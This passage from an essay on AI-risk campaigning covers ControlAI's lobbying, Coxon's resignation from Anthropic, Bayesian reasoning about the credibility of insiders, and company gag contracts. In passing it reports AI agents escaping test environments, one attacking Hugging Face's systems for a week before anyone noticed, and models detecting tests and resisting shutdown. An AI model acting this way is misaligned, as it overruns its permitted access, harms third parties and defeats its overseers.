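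A sceptic who commented on Alfour's essay counted only 35 of the 650 MPs among the signatories in February, and noted that 33 had signed a separate motion on AI that month. He looked up five of the 35 at random and found that only one, Ben Lake, had spoken about superintelligence. Lake's speech relied heavily on experiments by Apollo Research, which is awkward for Alfour, who disparages that kind of technical work. Alfour said the sceptic had overlooked the briefings and the Lords debates. The sceptic replied that the House of Lords debates five to ten subjects every working day.

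Interest has also grown in places where ControlAI has done much less. By Charbel-Raphael's count, 40 members of the US Congress have publicly discussed human-level AI or the loss of control over it, and the number has been doubling about every five and a half months. That is about 7% of Congress, close to the share of the House of Commons that had signed ControlAI's statement by May. ControlAI had met only 18 members of Congress. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because raising a subject in public is easier than signing a statement. Still, some of the British interest would probably have come without ControlAI, and García Martínez accepts that outside factors contributed.

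Ahmed (2026) reports in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* that by late July the campaign had the support of more than 125 lawmakers, and a new prime minister had appointed an AI minister who attends cabinet. Nothing in the report suggests that ControlAI's work led to the appointment. The group has mostly reached backbenchers. Official records show that, over roughly the period of the campaign, ministers met with the AI industry and its supporters at least 530 times and with ControlAI about once.

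A campaign can't fully control what its supporters ask for, either. Luciana Berger, the member of the Lords who leads this campaign, told Ahmed that success would mean official recognition of superintelligent AI as a security threat, with guardrails. She also wanted "serious and significant investment" in Britain's own AI capabilities. A government that found the guardrails difficult could make only the investment and still claim to have responded to the campaign.

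### Soares's case for plain speech

In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Nate Soares (2025), who leads MIRI, gives a different reason for telling officials about extinction. He argues that listeners will treat the concern as shameful if the speaker seems embarrassed by it, and are more likely to take it seriously if she presents it as a serious problem that Nobel laureates worry about. He recalls urging the other guests at a dinner to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest suggested that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that his own worries were much bigger, and that superintelligence might wipe everyone out, starting in as little as three years.

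Soares uses "courage" to mean saying what one thinks the real problem is. It does not require being rude or exaggerating one's views. Someone who thinks the risk is real but modest can also say so plainly.

Soares applies this to SB 1047, a California bill that would more or less have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction and to ask for rules with real force. The legislature weakened the bill and passed it, but the governor vetoed it. A friend of his who had helped draft it concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial and might have survived if they had weakened it further. Soares concluded that politicians had taken it for ordinary regulation of an ordinary industry. He argues that someone who believed everyone might die would hardly ask for an annual report, and that listeners notice the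 mismatch. He concedes that the episode could not settle the disagreement, since each of them saw it as support for what they already thought.

Soares's newer evidence was the reaction to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. They asked roughly seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one said they had no time. The friend who had helped with SB 1047 was surprised by how many prominent people were willing to endorse the book, but still wasn't sure that a blunter bill would have done better in 2023.

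Soares acknowledges how selective this evidence is. Few celebrities replied when he wrote to them without an introduction, and most elected officials declined to comment, though some praised the book privately. Praising a book is much easier than voting for a law that costs a local employer money. But the private praise fits the idea that some politicians are waiting for others to speak first.

A commenter objected to Soares's advice to present the danger as obvious, because listeners who don't find it obvious may feel that the speaker thinks they are idiots or doesn't realise how contentious her view is. The commenter would state the concern just as plainly but make it easy for listeners to disagree. Soares replied that he wasn't asking anyone to pretend.

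### Reaching the wider public

Arguments that persuade lawmakers may not persuade voters. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a randomised trial that the Social Change Lab ran in March 2026 with 3,467 British adults. Participants read about different harms from AI, and the researchers measured how willing they were to act on each. On a scale where environmental harms scored 100, job losses scored 58 and human extinction came last with 14. The post argues that campaigners should start with nearer harms when they talk to the public, but credits ControlAI with using extinction successfully on lawmakers.

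The two findings are compatible. A lawmaker in a private meeting has half an hour to ask questions, and someone can hand her a statement to sign at the end, whereas a voter who reads about extinction risk has no obvious next step. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt frontier AI development, drew about 300 people to its largest protest, in London in February 2026.

Campaigners can avoid part of this problem by paying to reach a bigger audience. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that ControlAI's own YouTube channel had just over 8,000 views across 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration with a creator had 1.6 million. Over the previous decade, the movement's donors had instead spent hundreds of millions of dollars on persuading elite institutions.

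A large audience also brings dangers. After an attack on a chief executive, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggested that such violence may be a foreseeable result of raising the alarm before building a broad coalition that could turn people's fear into political action.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

In September 2026 a single researcher reached far more people than any of these campaigns had. Jacob Coxon, 27, announced on X on 8 September that he was leaving Anthropic. He had moved there from OpenAI that year because he considered Anthropic more cautious, according to BNN Bloomberg's *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026). He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He said the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade,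 and that this was not a marketing stunt. He thought Anthropic was racing because it believed it was the only responsible company, as Chivers (2026) reported in *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'*.

The next day he told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's value, because he had left after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested (become his to keep). He still held shares in OpenAI. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried about what would come next, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He said models already detect when someone is testing them, which makes them harder to monitor.

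Coxon was not yet an independent public voice by the strict definition, because of his OpenAI shares. They gave him a reason to keep quiet, though a sceptic who thinks talk of doom inflates the value of AI companies could see them as a reason to exaggerate. He revealed no secret misconduct, and the heads of several AI companies had signed a statement about extinction risk three years earlier. His warning was unusual because he had just been building the models and gave up money to leave, and people tend to believe a warning more when the speaker loses something by giving it.

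The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune, *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Mills put the figure at more than 115 million views. A view may mean only that a post appeared on someone's screen, so probably far fewer people read the posts, but the number must still have been very large.

Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with Coxon. One of them, Evan Hubinger, added that Anthropic was "trying its best" but did not yet have a plan to ensure that an AI system more capable than people would obey its creators. He thought the risk from current models was low. Senator Bernie Sanders endorsed Coxon's concerns within a day and promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. He introduced it later that month with Representative Greg Casar, but it has not become law.

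Much of this might have happened without Coxon. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had already called for an international effort to pace automated AI development. That summer OpenAI and Anthropic had each announced that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Members of Congress from both parties had introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, and Sanders was already calling for safeguards. He may well have been planning a bill, and the resignation may only have given him a good occasion to announce it.

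Coxon has a stronger claim to credit for the audience and for the exchange with Hubinger, who was responding directly to him. Millions of people saw a senior safety researcher confirm that the company had no plan for controlling a system more capable than people. An outside critic could have alleged this but not confirmed it. The press reports from that week don't describe a legislator who dropped her opposition to regulation because of the posts or a company that changed its plans, either of which would be better evidence of political influence.

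### Limits and replies

Coxon's knowledge of the newest models will go out of date, and most campaigners never had any. Without such knowledge, campaigners can contest only what becomes public. In July 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was testing escaped its test area and attacked the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. According to Ahmed, it had reportedly been loose for a week before OpenAI realised. The public found out because Hugging Face detected the attack and disclosed it. If the agent had damaged only OpenAI's own systems, campaigners might never have heard of it.

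Speaking to the public also encourages simplification. Coxon wrote about what "the people building AI" believe, though many of his colleagues disagree with him, and the Associated Press report changed this to "some". ControlAI once ran a campaign against deepfakes (fake images and recordings made with AI). A commenter on Alfour's essay called the campaign misleading and suspected that its real aim was to slow AI down. Alfour denied that it was misleading and said the full arguments were in an accompanying report. The Social Change Lab's results also tempt campaigners who mainly fear extinction to talk about water, because doing so could win more support.

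García Martínez's rule is not to make an argument to one person that others couldn't repeat. She argues that politicians compare notes and will stop trusting a speaker who they discover has given them different versions.

Charbel-Raphael's complaint that campaigners for a moratorium overlook modest measures that could pass is harder to answer. ControlAI can fairly point out that its British statement asks only for binding regulation and that the amendment it helped draft covers only emergencies. García Martínez advises campaigners to decide in advance which parts of a proposal are essential and to give way on the rest. Soares would say that modest measures are part of the problem because they suggest that the danger is modest too. None of them has shown that making a large demand helps a smaller measure pass. A legislator has limited time, so working on a moratorium leaves her less of it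 for incident reporting.

Charbel-Raphael also suspects that events raise awareness better than campaigners can. He thinks that Mythos, a model that Anthropic judged too dangerous for general release, and incidents involving the US Department of War did so much more than any open letter had. If so, campaigners might do better to tell officials what to do and rely on future accidents to show why it is needed. He only partly accepts this, because after Mythos officials took cyberattacks more seriously, but not engineered diseases or the loss of control over AI.

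Berger's experience supports his doubts. She told Ahmed that when OpenAI's agent attacked Hugging Face, she could not believe how far down the news she had to scroll to find it. People have to hear about an accident before it can alarm them, and even then they may misunderstand it. Parliamentarians were very surprised to learn from García Martínez that no engineer programs a model to deceive its users or resist shutdown, and that even leading experts don't know how to prevent this behavior. Someone who doesn't know this could easily mistake an escaped agent for an ordinary software fault.

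She does agree that officials need something to do. One parliamentarian interrupted her halfway through a briefing to say that he could go home "very aware" and still not know what to do. She now raises the next steps much earlier in her meetings.

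## How affiliation affects public credibility

Few readers of Coxon's warning could check it. Most had no way to inspect Anthropic's models and would not have known what to look for, so they had to judge the warning partly by who was giving it.

One way to make that judgement precise is to ask how much more likely a person would be to say something if it were true than if it were false. Statisticians call this number a likelihood ratio. If the speaker would say the same thing either way, the ratio is 1 and a listener learns nothing from it, however expert the speaker is. The higher the ratio, the more the statement should change the listener's mind.

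Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that a new AI model poses a high risk of catastrophe. Her odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. A campaigner then tells her that the risk is high. She thinks the campaigner would be 95% likely to say this if it were true and 60% likely to say it if it were false, since giving warnings is a campaigner's job. She multiplies her odds by the ratio of 95 to 60, about 1.6, and gets about 0.4, which is a probability of about 28%.

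Now suppose the listener hears the warning instead from an employee of the company that built the model, who will lose her job for giving it. Most employees would keep quiet even if the risk were high, so the listener puts the chance of such a warning at only 20% in that case. But hardly anyone would give up a good job to raise a false alarm, so she puts the chance at 2% if the risk is low. The ratio is 10, which raises her belief that the risk is high from 20% to about 71%.

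A listener who thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk is high would learn very little from a company scientist who told her it was low. She might expect to hear that 95% of the time if it were true and 80% of the time if it were false. That is a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, so her estimate of the chance that the risk is high would fall only to about 17%.

A company salary affects the credibility of reassurances and warnings very differently. Employees have a reason to reassure people whatever they privately think, so their reassurances are weak evidence. For the same reason, their warnings can be strong evidence. A warning that leads to an employee losing her job is a statement against interest, meaning a claim that is more believable because making it harms the speaker.

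Campaigners can make statements against interest too. Suppose the campaigner in the example always calls the risk either high or low. The listener estimates that she would call it low 40% of the time if it were low, and only 5% of the time if it were high. If she did call it low, the listener's belief that the risk is high should fall to about 3%. The company scientist could not reassure the listener nearly as much.

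### Sincere but mistaken

A sacrifice is better evidence that a speaker is sincere than that she is right. AI companies employ many people who were worried about catastrophe before they were hired, and one of them might resign in protest because she had misjudged the danger. If the listener thinks this would happen 10% of the time when the risk is low, instead of 2%, the ratio drops from 10 to 2 and the warning raises the listener's belief only to about 33%. The original example therefore depended heavily on the 2% figure, and a sceptic could reasonably choose a higher one. The speaker's history may help to settle the matter, since a resignation is harder to explain away if she joined the company thinking that the danger was exaggerated.

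The number of other employees who could have spoken also matters. If the risk is low and each of 100 employees independently has a 2% chance of raising a false alarm, there is about an 87% chance that at least one will. A listener who knows only that somebody at the company has given a warning should raise her belief that the risk is high from 20% to about 22%. Twenty warnings from the same 100 people would be much stronger evidence, because she would expect only about two if the risk were low. She should still discount them somewhat, since colleagues influence one another.

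By this reasoning, the July 2026 letter from AI company employees, which had more than 1,300 signatures by Nolan's count, was in one respect better evidence than Coxon's resignation, although each signer gave up much less than Coxon did. Nolan reported that Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on overseeing AI systems, responded to Coxon with a claim about the whole workforce: "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Outsiders can't verify this claim, but if it is accurate, it should worry them more than one more frightened person would, because senior staff usually know more and have more to lose.

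### Warnings that are harder to judge

Some warnings about a product also advertise it. When Anthropic withheld Mythos from general release, it said the model was very good at finding security flaws in software. Masnick wrote in *dario amodei*, a collection of posts on the technology site Techdirt, that people could see this as either the greatest marketing hype ever or appropriate caution, and that the truth was probably in between. People in the industry had told him the model was useful but not magical.

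A company might well call its model dangerously capable whether or not it was, because customers and investors want capable models. Listeners can learn more from such a warning by separating the claims that help sales from those that don't. "Our model can break into most computer systems" might raise the company's value. Hubinger's statement that Anthropic had no plan for making a much more capable system obey its creators is harder to use in a sales pitch. Both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public when he made it, and Anthropic hoped for a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, according to Nolan. Anthropic may also benefit from a reputation for candour, as some cynics would point out, but less directly than from a reputation for having the best model.

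A reputation for building dangerous products can also hurt a company. In June 2026 the Trump administration put export controls on two newly released Anthropic models, and the company shut down access to them. According to Masnick, the government acted after Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, reported a jailbreak to officials.

An employee's warning is also harder to judge if her employer approved it. Marks wrote that he was speaking for himself and not for Anthropic, but readers could not tell whether anyone at the company had encouraged him or disapproved. If the company has approved a warning, the employee probably risks little by giving it, and listeners have to consider what the company would have let her say. It might approve a general statement that AI is dangerous, which makes the company look honest, but block an account of a particular test that its own model failed.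 A general warning with the company's approval should therefore count for little, but a specific and embarrassing one should still count for a lot, since the company had a good reason to stop it.

Punishing critics can make their warnings slightly more credible, but it also makes other employees' silence much less informative. Suppose employees can speak without penalty, and that 90% of them would give a warning if the risk were high and 10% if it were low. A warning is then 9 times as likely if the risk is high, a ratio almost as high as for the employee who lost her job. If a randomly chosen employee has said nothing, the listener's belief that the risk is high should fall from 20% to below 3%. In the original example, where the employee lost her job for speaking, silence would have lowered it only to about 17%. A company that wants people to believe its reassurances therefore has a reason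 to leave its staff free to contradict them.

Former employees may have new interests. One who has joined a rival gains if customers decide that her old employer is reckless. Her criticism is more believable if it also applies to her new employer, or if she made it before she was considering the new job. Coxon criticised both OpenAI and Anthropic while he still owned shares in OpenAI, so his warning is hard to explain as an attempt to help one against the other.

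A former employee who joins a campaign will probably repeat her warning many times, and her salary now depends on it. The repetitions add little to what she said when she resigned, but they don't take anything away from it. Any facts she brought with her are as useful as before if someone else can check them. The main risk for listeners is counting one person's judgement ten times after seeing ten interviews with her.

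### How people respond to company funding

The likelihood ratio describes how a careful listener would reason, but people may not respond that way. Much of the experimental evidence comes from medicine, where readers have long had to decide how much to trust research funded by drug companies.

Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) gave 269 American physicians summaries of trials of three invented drugs. The trials had low, medium or high scientific rigour. Some summaries named a drug company as the funder, some named the National Institutes of Health (a US government agency), and some named no funder. Each physician read three of the 27 versions (Darrow 2012, *When Do Doctors Discount Clinical Trial Results?*). The physicians could tell strong trials from weak ones, but they found company-funded results less believable and were less willing to act on them, whatever the quality of the trial.

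Kesselheim and colleagues found this worrying because they thought a trial's methods should matter more than who paid for it. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures*, a commentary on the experiment, explains why the physicians might have been rational. A reader can see how many patients were in a trial, but not whether the company withheld data, left other trials unpublished or hired a ghostwriter. If these hidden faults are more common in company-funded research, a reader should discount it even when the visible methods are excellent. The commentary adds that a few notorious cases do not establish how much more common the faults are, so it is unclear how large the discount should be.

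The same reasoning applies to a safety report from an AI company. An outsider can assess the tests in the report but cannot see any tests the company ran and left out.

Other experiments have produced less consistent results. In *Knowledge of ghostwriting and financial conflicts-of-interest reduces the perceived credibility*, Lacasse and Leo (2011) gave hospital clinicians one of two descriptions of an invented antidepressant study. Clinicians rated the study about 31% less credible when its lead investigator disclosed several conflicts of interest.

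Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014), in *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, found that disclosing funding or conflicts of interest had no large effect on doctors' confidence in a trial's conclusions. They randomly assigned 354 French general practitioners to read a summary of one of 75 real company-funded trials with no disclosure, with the funder's name, or with both the funder's name and the researchers' conflicts. Average confidence differed between the groups by at most 0.6 points on a scale from 0 to 10. They designed the experiment to detect only a large difference, so it could have missed a modest drop in confidence.

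*The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* (Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues, 2019) found even less of a reaction among 395 Dutch psychiatrists. Each read a summary of an invented trial of a new antipsychotic drug and rated the trial's credibility on a ten-point scale. The average was 4.64 when the summary disclosed company funding and 4.76 when it did not, a difference that could easily have arisen by chance. Afterwards the psychiatrists largely agreed that drug companies can influence results (an average of 8.0 out of 10), so they evidently knew about the problem in general but did not apply that knowledge to this trial.

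This experiment also comes close to testing how people respond to statements against interest. Half of the psychiatrists read that the new drug worked better than an established one, and half read that it worked no better and had important side effects. The second group found its result more credible, by 5.10 to 4.29. If the psychiatrists had reasoned like the listener in the example, this gap would have been wider when a drug company had paid for the trial, because a company would rather not report that its drug had failed. Tijdink and colleagues found no sign of a wider gap. The psychiatrists seem to have distrusted favorable results regardless of who paid for the trial.

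The public may not give a statement made against the speaker's own interest the weight it deserves. But a resignation in the news is much more conspicuous than a line about funding at the bottom of a summary, and people may react more strongly when the speaker's loss is the main point of the story.

*The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims* (Barnes, Johnston and colleagues, 2018) made the conflict of interest more conspicuous. In the first experiment, 439 college students read unfamiliar scientific claims, some of which came with a sentence attacking the research or the scientist. One claim was that a chemical in a foot powder reduced the risk of some cancers. The attack might be that the study had no control group, that the scientist had invented data, or that the powder's manufacturer had paid him as a consultant for years.

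Alleging that a scientist had a financial conflict of interest reduced support for his claim by an average of 0.59 points on a six-point scale, compared with 0.63 for alleging a flaw in the study and 0.70 for alleging that he fabricated the data. The differences between these effects were too small to be statistically reliable. Calling the scientist sloppy or saying that he had a poor degree had little or no effect.

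People seem to pay less attention to a conflict of interest when it is mentioned only in passing. In *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues (2025) showed people short news articles in which one scientist made a claim and another person called it debatable. Some critics had a vested interest, such as a job at a firm that made weight-loss pills. Students gave these critics slightly less weight, but the vested interest made little difference to two other groups, one recruited online and one from the general Australian population.

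Together, the two studies suggest that a conflict of interest damages credibility most when somebody points it out. If that holds for AI, many readers will pass over the words "a researcher at Google DeepMind" in a news story but become suspicious when an opponent says that the researcher owns shares in the company. A company scientist may then also weaken an independent researcher's warning by disputing it, even when the article names his employer.

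### Whether disclosure restores trust

A speaker with a conflict of interest can at least disclose it, as Karnofsky did when he brought up his marriage to Anthropic's president in an interview. Disclosure gives listeners a reason to discount what the speaker says but also a reason to think the speaker is honest, so it is not obvious whether it raises or lowers their trust.

The medical research is mixed too. *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships* summarises a few earlier experiments in which people who learned of company funding thought less of the research and trusted the researchers less. Larger financial conflicts had a stronger negative effect. But people who said such conflicts worried them were not much less willing to take part in the trials. The Incidental Economist mentions other studies in which patients trusted their doctors more after the doctors disclosed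 a conflict.

Disclosing a conflict of interest can leave listeners worse off if it makes them trust the speaker more. The same commentary cites a 2005 review, which concluded that conflicts of interest influence people subconsciously and that disclosing them neither removes the bias nor improves the research. If a company scientist would call a model safe whether or not it was, he would presumably still do so after mentioning his shares in the company. His disclosure doesn't make his reassurance stronger evidence that the model is safe, so a listener who finds him more convincing because he was frank about the shares is making a mistake.

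Kesselheim and colleagues thought disclosure was important but other remedies were more fundamental, such as publishing the trial plan and data and having independent reviewers assess the outcomes. AI companies could do similar things with their safety tests, because people have less need to work out a speaker's motives when they can rely on someone else to check the claim.

### Scientists who take sides

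Many researchers avoid campaigning because they fear that people will stop believing their science. Kotcher and colleagues (2017) tested this fear in an experiment with more than 1,200 American adults. Participants read a short biography of an invented climate scientist and one of six versions of a Facebook post in which he promoted an interview. In the mildest version, he only reported recent evidence. In others, he called for climate action in general, limits on emissions from coal power stations, or more nuclear power stations.

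One of the researchers reported the results in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?*. Wilson's credibility fell noticeably only when he advocated nuclear power, and he lost none when he called for limits on coal. Eos' *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests* describes the loss over nuclear power as slight. Kotcher's team suspected that people were reacting to the particular policy rather than to a scientist recommending one.

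Some of the same researchers then studied other topics with 2,453 American adults. In *Controversy matters*, Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017) compared scientists who only gave information about flu, marijuana, climate change or severe weather with scientists who also recommended a solution. Recommending a solution sometimes raised the scientist's credibility, and in one case lowered it. Much of the effect depended on the motives readers saw in the scientist, especially whether they thought the scientist wanted to serve the public or to persuade it.

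This is encouraging for AI researchers, within limits. Wilson wrote a single Facebook post, and the participants never saw the interview. Nobody tested what would have happened if he had joined a rally, worked for a campaign or criticised a political party. No critics answered him either, whereas an AI researcher who calls for a halt to frontier development can expect companies to attack her argument and her motives. The ecologist and climate scientist Simon Donner welcomed the findings but warned scientists not to take them as a "green light" to say anything without thinking of the consequences, according to *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017).

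People also support scientists' advocacy less when it involves a specific proposal. In research described by Scientific American, 62% of Americans and 51% of Germans supported scientists who advocate carbon taxes, fewer than supported scientists who endorse policies in principle. Similarly, more people may approve of an AI researcher asking for "safety" than for a particular law.

The experiments with Wilson measured whether people found him credible, not whether they changed their minds about the climate, which the psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky told Eos was a different question. A scientist who says only what everybody already accepts could stay credible without changing anyone's mind.

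### Different audiences and former employees

According to van Antwerpen and colleagues, surveys in the United States and Britain show that people trust scientists more than politicians or the news, particularly those scientists who work for institutions or charities rather than private industry. The questions were about scientists in general, and people might answer differently about AI, where many of the best-known experts work for companies.

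Responses also vary by audience. *There is not one public* describes a study of 68 countries which found that people in Western Europe, the Nordic countries and East Asia trusted scientists more than people in Russia and parts of Eastern Europe, Latin America and Africa did. In the experiment with Dr. Wilson, conservatives found him less credible than other participants did, even when he made no recommendation. An audience may distrust a speaker because of the group she appears to belong to, before she has said anything controversial.

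Affiliation may have hurt Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic. In April 2026 the US Commerce Department chose him to run the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, its office for evaluating frontier models. Within days the department replaced him with Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official. A Commerce official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026).

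The change of director is on the record, but the explanation for it comes from the press. According to MeriTalk's *Trump administration taps Chris Fall to lead CAISI*, The Washington Post reported that Burns had to leave after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. The Hill also attributed his removal to his ties to the company, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months*. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, said the centre's director had been "hired and then fired within days" but gave no reason.

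If the press explanation is right, the White House probably saw Burns's old job as a sign of which side he was on in its legal fight with Anthropic, not as a sign that he would be too lenient with AI companies. Anthropic had told the Pentagon that it could not use the company's models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the same administration, called the decision dumb but predictable, and thought that a Democratic administration would have done the same to a safety researcher from Elon Musk's xAI. The government lost a technical expert of a kind it has few of. Fall resigned after about three months, and in November the centre still had no permanent director.

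Burns's case suggests that leaving a company does not automatically restore a person's credibility. How much she recovers ought to depend on why people doubted her. If they doubted her because of her financial stake, she can sell her shares, and her later reassurances should then carry more weight because she no longer gains from them. Suppose a listener thinks that a former employee with no remaining stake would call the risk low 90% of the time if it were low and 40% of the time if it were high. Her reassurance would reduce the listener's estimate of the probability that the risk is high from 20% to 10%, while the current employee's would reduce it to 17%.

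Other ties last longer. A former employee may keep her friends at the company, hope to work there again, or be reluctant to admit that she spent five years on something harmful. She may also have absorbed her colleagues' opinions so thoroughly that she no longer recognizes them as opinions. And if an audience distrusts her because it dislikes her former employer, selling her shares won't help. The experiments described here compared different speakers, or different descriptions of the same speaker, so they don't measure how quickly trust recovers when a real person changes jobs.

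Working at an AI company may make someone's later warnings much more credible, but it may also bar her from posts that require people with different political loyalties to see her as neutral.

### Conflicts of interest outside the companies

Independent people have interests too, beginning with their donors. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) reported that allies of Anthropic back organisations that publicise the possible harms of AI. An earlier article in the same newspaper, the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), reported that one of President Biden's top technology advisers brought in staff who went on to push for policies that Anthropic supported. Both the adviser and the staff had ties to a non-profit that received money from a major investor in Anthropic, and some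 people called this a conflict of interest.

A connection of this kind doesn't show that a warning is false, or that the donor asked for it. A listener can learn more by asking whether the donor would gain if people believed the warning. An investor in Anthropic might profit from a rule that Anthropic can easily meet and its rivals cannot. The same investor would probably lose a great deal if governments halted all frontier development, as MIRI would like. So the investment is a reason for suspicion when a group the investor funds asks for such a rule, but hardly a reason when the group asks for a halt.

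Campaign goals can bias people who have no link to any company. A campaign group chooses facts that support its demand, and its staff have less reason to look for evidence on the other side. This is why the listener in the example thought a campaigner would be 60% likely to warn her about a model that was not very dangerous. She could believe this of an honest campaigner who tends to read ambiguous evidence as alarming and to keep quiet when the evidence is reassuring.

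Careers can have the same effect. After writing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares would find it painful and embarrassing to announce that the danger had turned out to be small. People who work for less famous organisations could lose their jobs if the public stopped worrying. A company scientist has the opposite incentive, since her shares would fall if she announced that the danger was large, and she usually has much more money at stake.

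An independent speaker can become more credible by warning more selectively, without a sacrifice as dramatic as resigning. If the campaigner still warned 95% of the time when the risk was high but only 10% of the time when it was low, the ratio of those two rates would rise from about 1.6 to 9.5. Her warning would then raise the listener's estimate of the chance that the risk is high from 20% to about 70%, almost as much as the warning from the employee who lost her job.

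The listener would need a way to know that the campaigner was selective. Before a model's release, the campaigner could say which test results would worry her and which would not, and then keep to that. She could also publish findings that don't suit her cause. The writer who compared the productivity of insiders and outsiders thinks outsiders should put their reputation for saying what they believe, and why, ahead of good relations with the companies. That reputation may sometimes matter more than good relations with donors, too. If a campaign group announced that a new model was safer than it had feared, it might disappoint some of its supporters, but people would have more reason to listen the next time it raised the alarm.

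## How working inside affects speech and judgement

An employee who says nothing alarming about her company may be keeping her worries to herself, or she may have stopped worrying. Outsiders can't tell which. If she is only keeping quiet, she can still raise her worries in a meeting, or publish them if she ever leaves. If she stopped worrying because of good evidence, nothing has been lost. But if her friendships or her shares in the company changed her mind, she probably doesn't know that, and a promise of free speech wouldn't help because she no longer has any worries to voice.

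### Contracts and the law

Companies can limit what employees say through two kinds of contract. A confidentiality agreement covers information, so it might stop a researcher from publishing the results of an unreleased test. A non-disparagement agreement forbids a current or former employee from criticising the employer, so it also covers opinions, including those anyone could form by reading a newspaper. A company can have good reasons for confidentiality, since rivals would like to see its results and criminals could use some of them, but a ban on criticism seems to benefit only the company.

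Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement with non-disparagement and nondisclosure terms. Vox reported that month that it barred them from criticising the company for life, and even from admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, which was likely to be worth millions of dollars. They had already earned this equity, so OpenAI was offering them nothing extra for their silence. Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned because he had lost trust in the leadership's ability to handle very capable AI responsibly, left without signing.

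Sam Altman apologised on 18 May. In a post quoted in Neowin's *OpenAI reportedly threatened ex-employees of their vested equity if they criticize publicly*, he wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. He said he had not known about the provision and should have. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019. According to Gizmodo, leaked documents that Vox published a few days later suggested Altman had known, because he and other senior executives had signed papers containing the threat. The signatures don't prove that he knew, since executives sometimes sign documents they haven't read.

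On 23 May, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company was releasing most of them from the ban on criticism. The exceptions were agreements in which OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the employee, according to a statement in a CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles. OpenAI also said it would drop the ban from its standard departure papers.

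Altman may well be right that OpenAI never took anyone's shares, but a threat can keep people quiet even if nobody carries it out. The secrecy also misled the public, because someone who believed that former employees were free to speak could reasonably have taken their silence as a good sign. As the earlier example showed, silence is much weaker evidence when speaking carries a penalty, but listeners can't allow for a penalty they don't know about.

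Anthropic also used secret non-disparagement agreements. Carlsmith (2025) writes in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that the company has since stopped using them and no longer enforces the old ones. Confidentiality obligations still apply at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and they can be long-lasting. One person told reporters in 2024 that the papers he had signed on joining OpenAI still kept him from speaking completely freely.

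Since January 2026, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has given some employees limited protection. It bars companies from using contracts or punishment to prevent these employees from reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a breach of SB 53. The protection covers reports to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager with power over the problem. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous way to report inside the company.

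These rules cover people whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so a researcher who trains models might not qualify. They also don't protect statements to journalists or on social media. Coxon's warning on X disclosed no particular violation, so it was not the kind of report the law is meant to protect. A law like this can help an employee who has evidence of a particular danger, but it does little for one who thinks her company's whole strategy is a mistake.

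### Carlsmith's terms and informal pressure

Joe Carlsmith had written about the dangers of AI for years at Open Philanthropy before he joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of Claude, its AI model. He worried that the job would restrict his public writing, so he agreed terms beforehand. Anthropic has to approve anything he publishes specifically about his work there. He can write freely about everything else, including AI, if he makes clear that he is speaking only for himself. He also planned to keep the communications staff informally updated on his upcoming writing about AI.

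The post announcing this was a good first test, since he showed it to Anthropic's communications staff before publishing it. It was at least as harsh as what most outside critics have said. He wrote that the technology had a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's entire future, that Anthropic itself might play an important part in this, and that no company, including Anthropic, had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely.

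The terms are generous compared with the review process that a former OpenAI employee described to Transformer. But Carlsmith needs approval to discuss the subject on which he will have the most inside knowledge. He can say that AI might kill everyone, as he had for years, but Anthropic could stop him from describing a particular failure in his own project. He also had a reputation and a good job when he negotiated. A recent graduate might find it harder to get the same terms, or might not think to ask for them.

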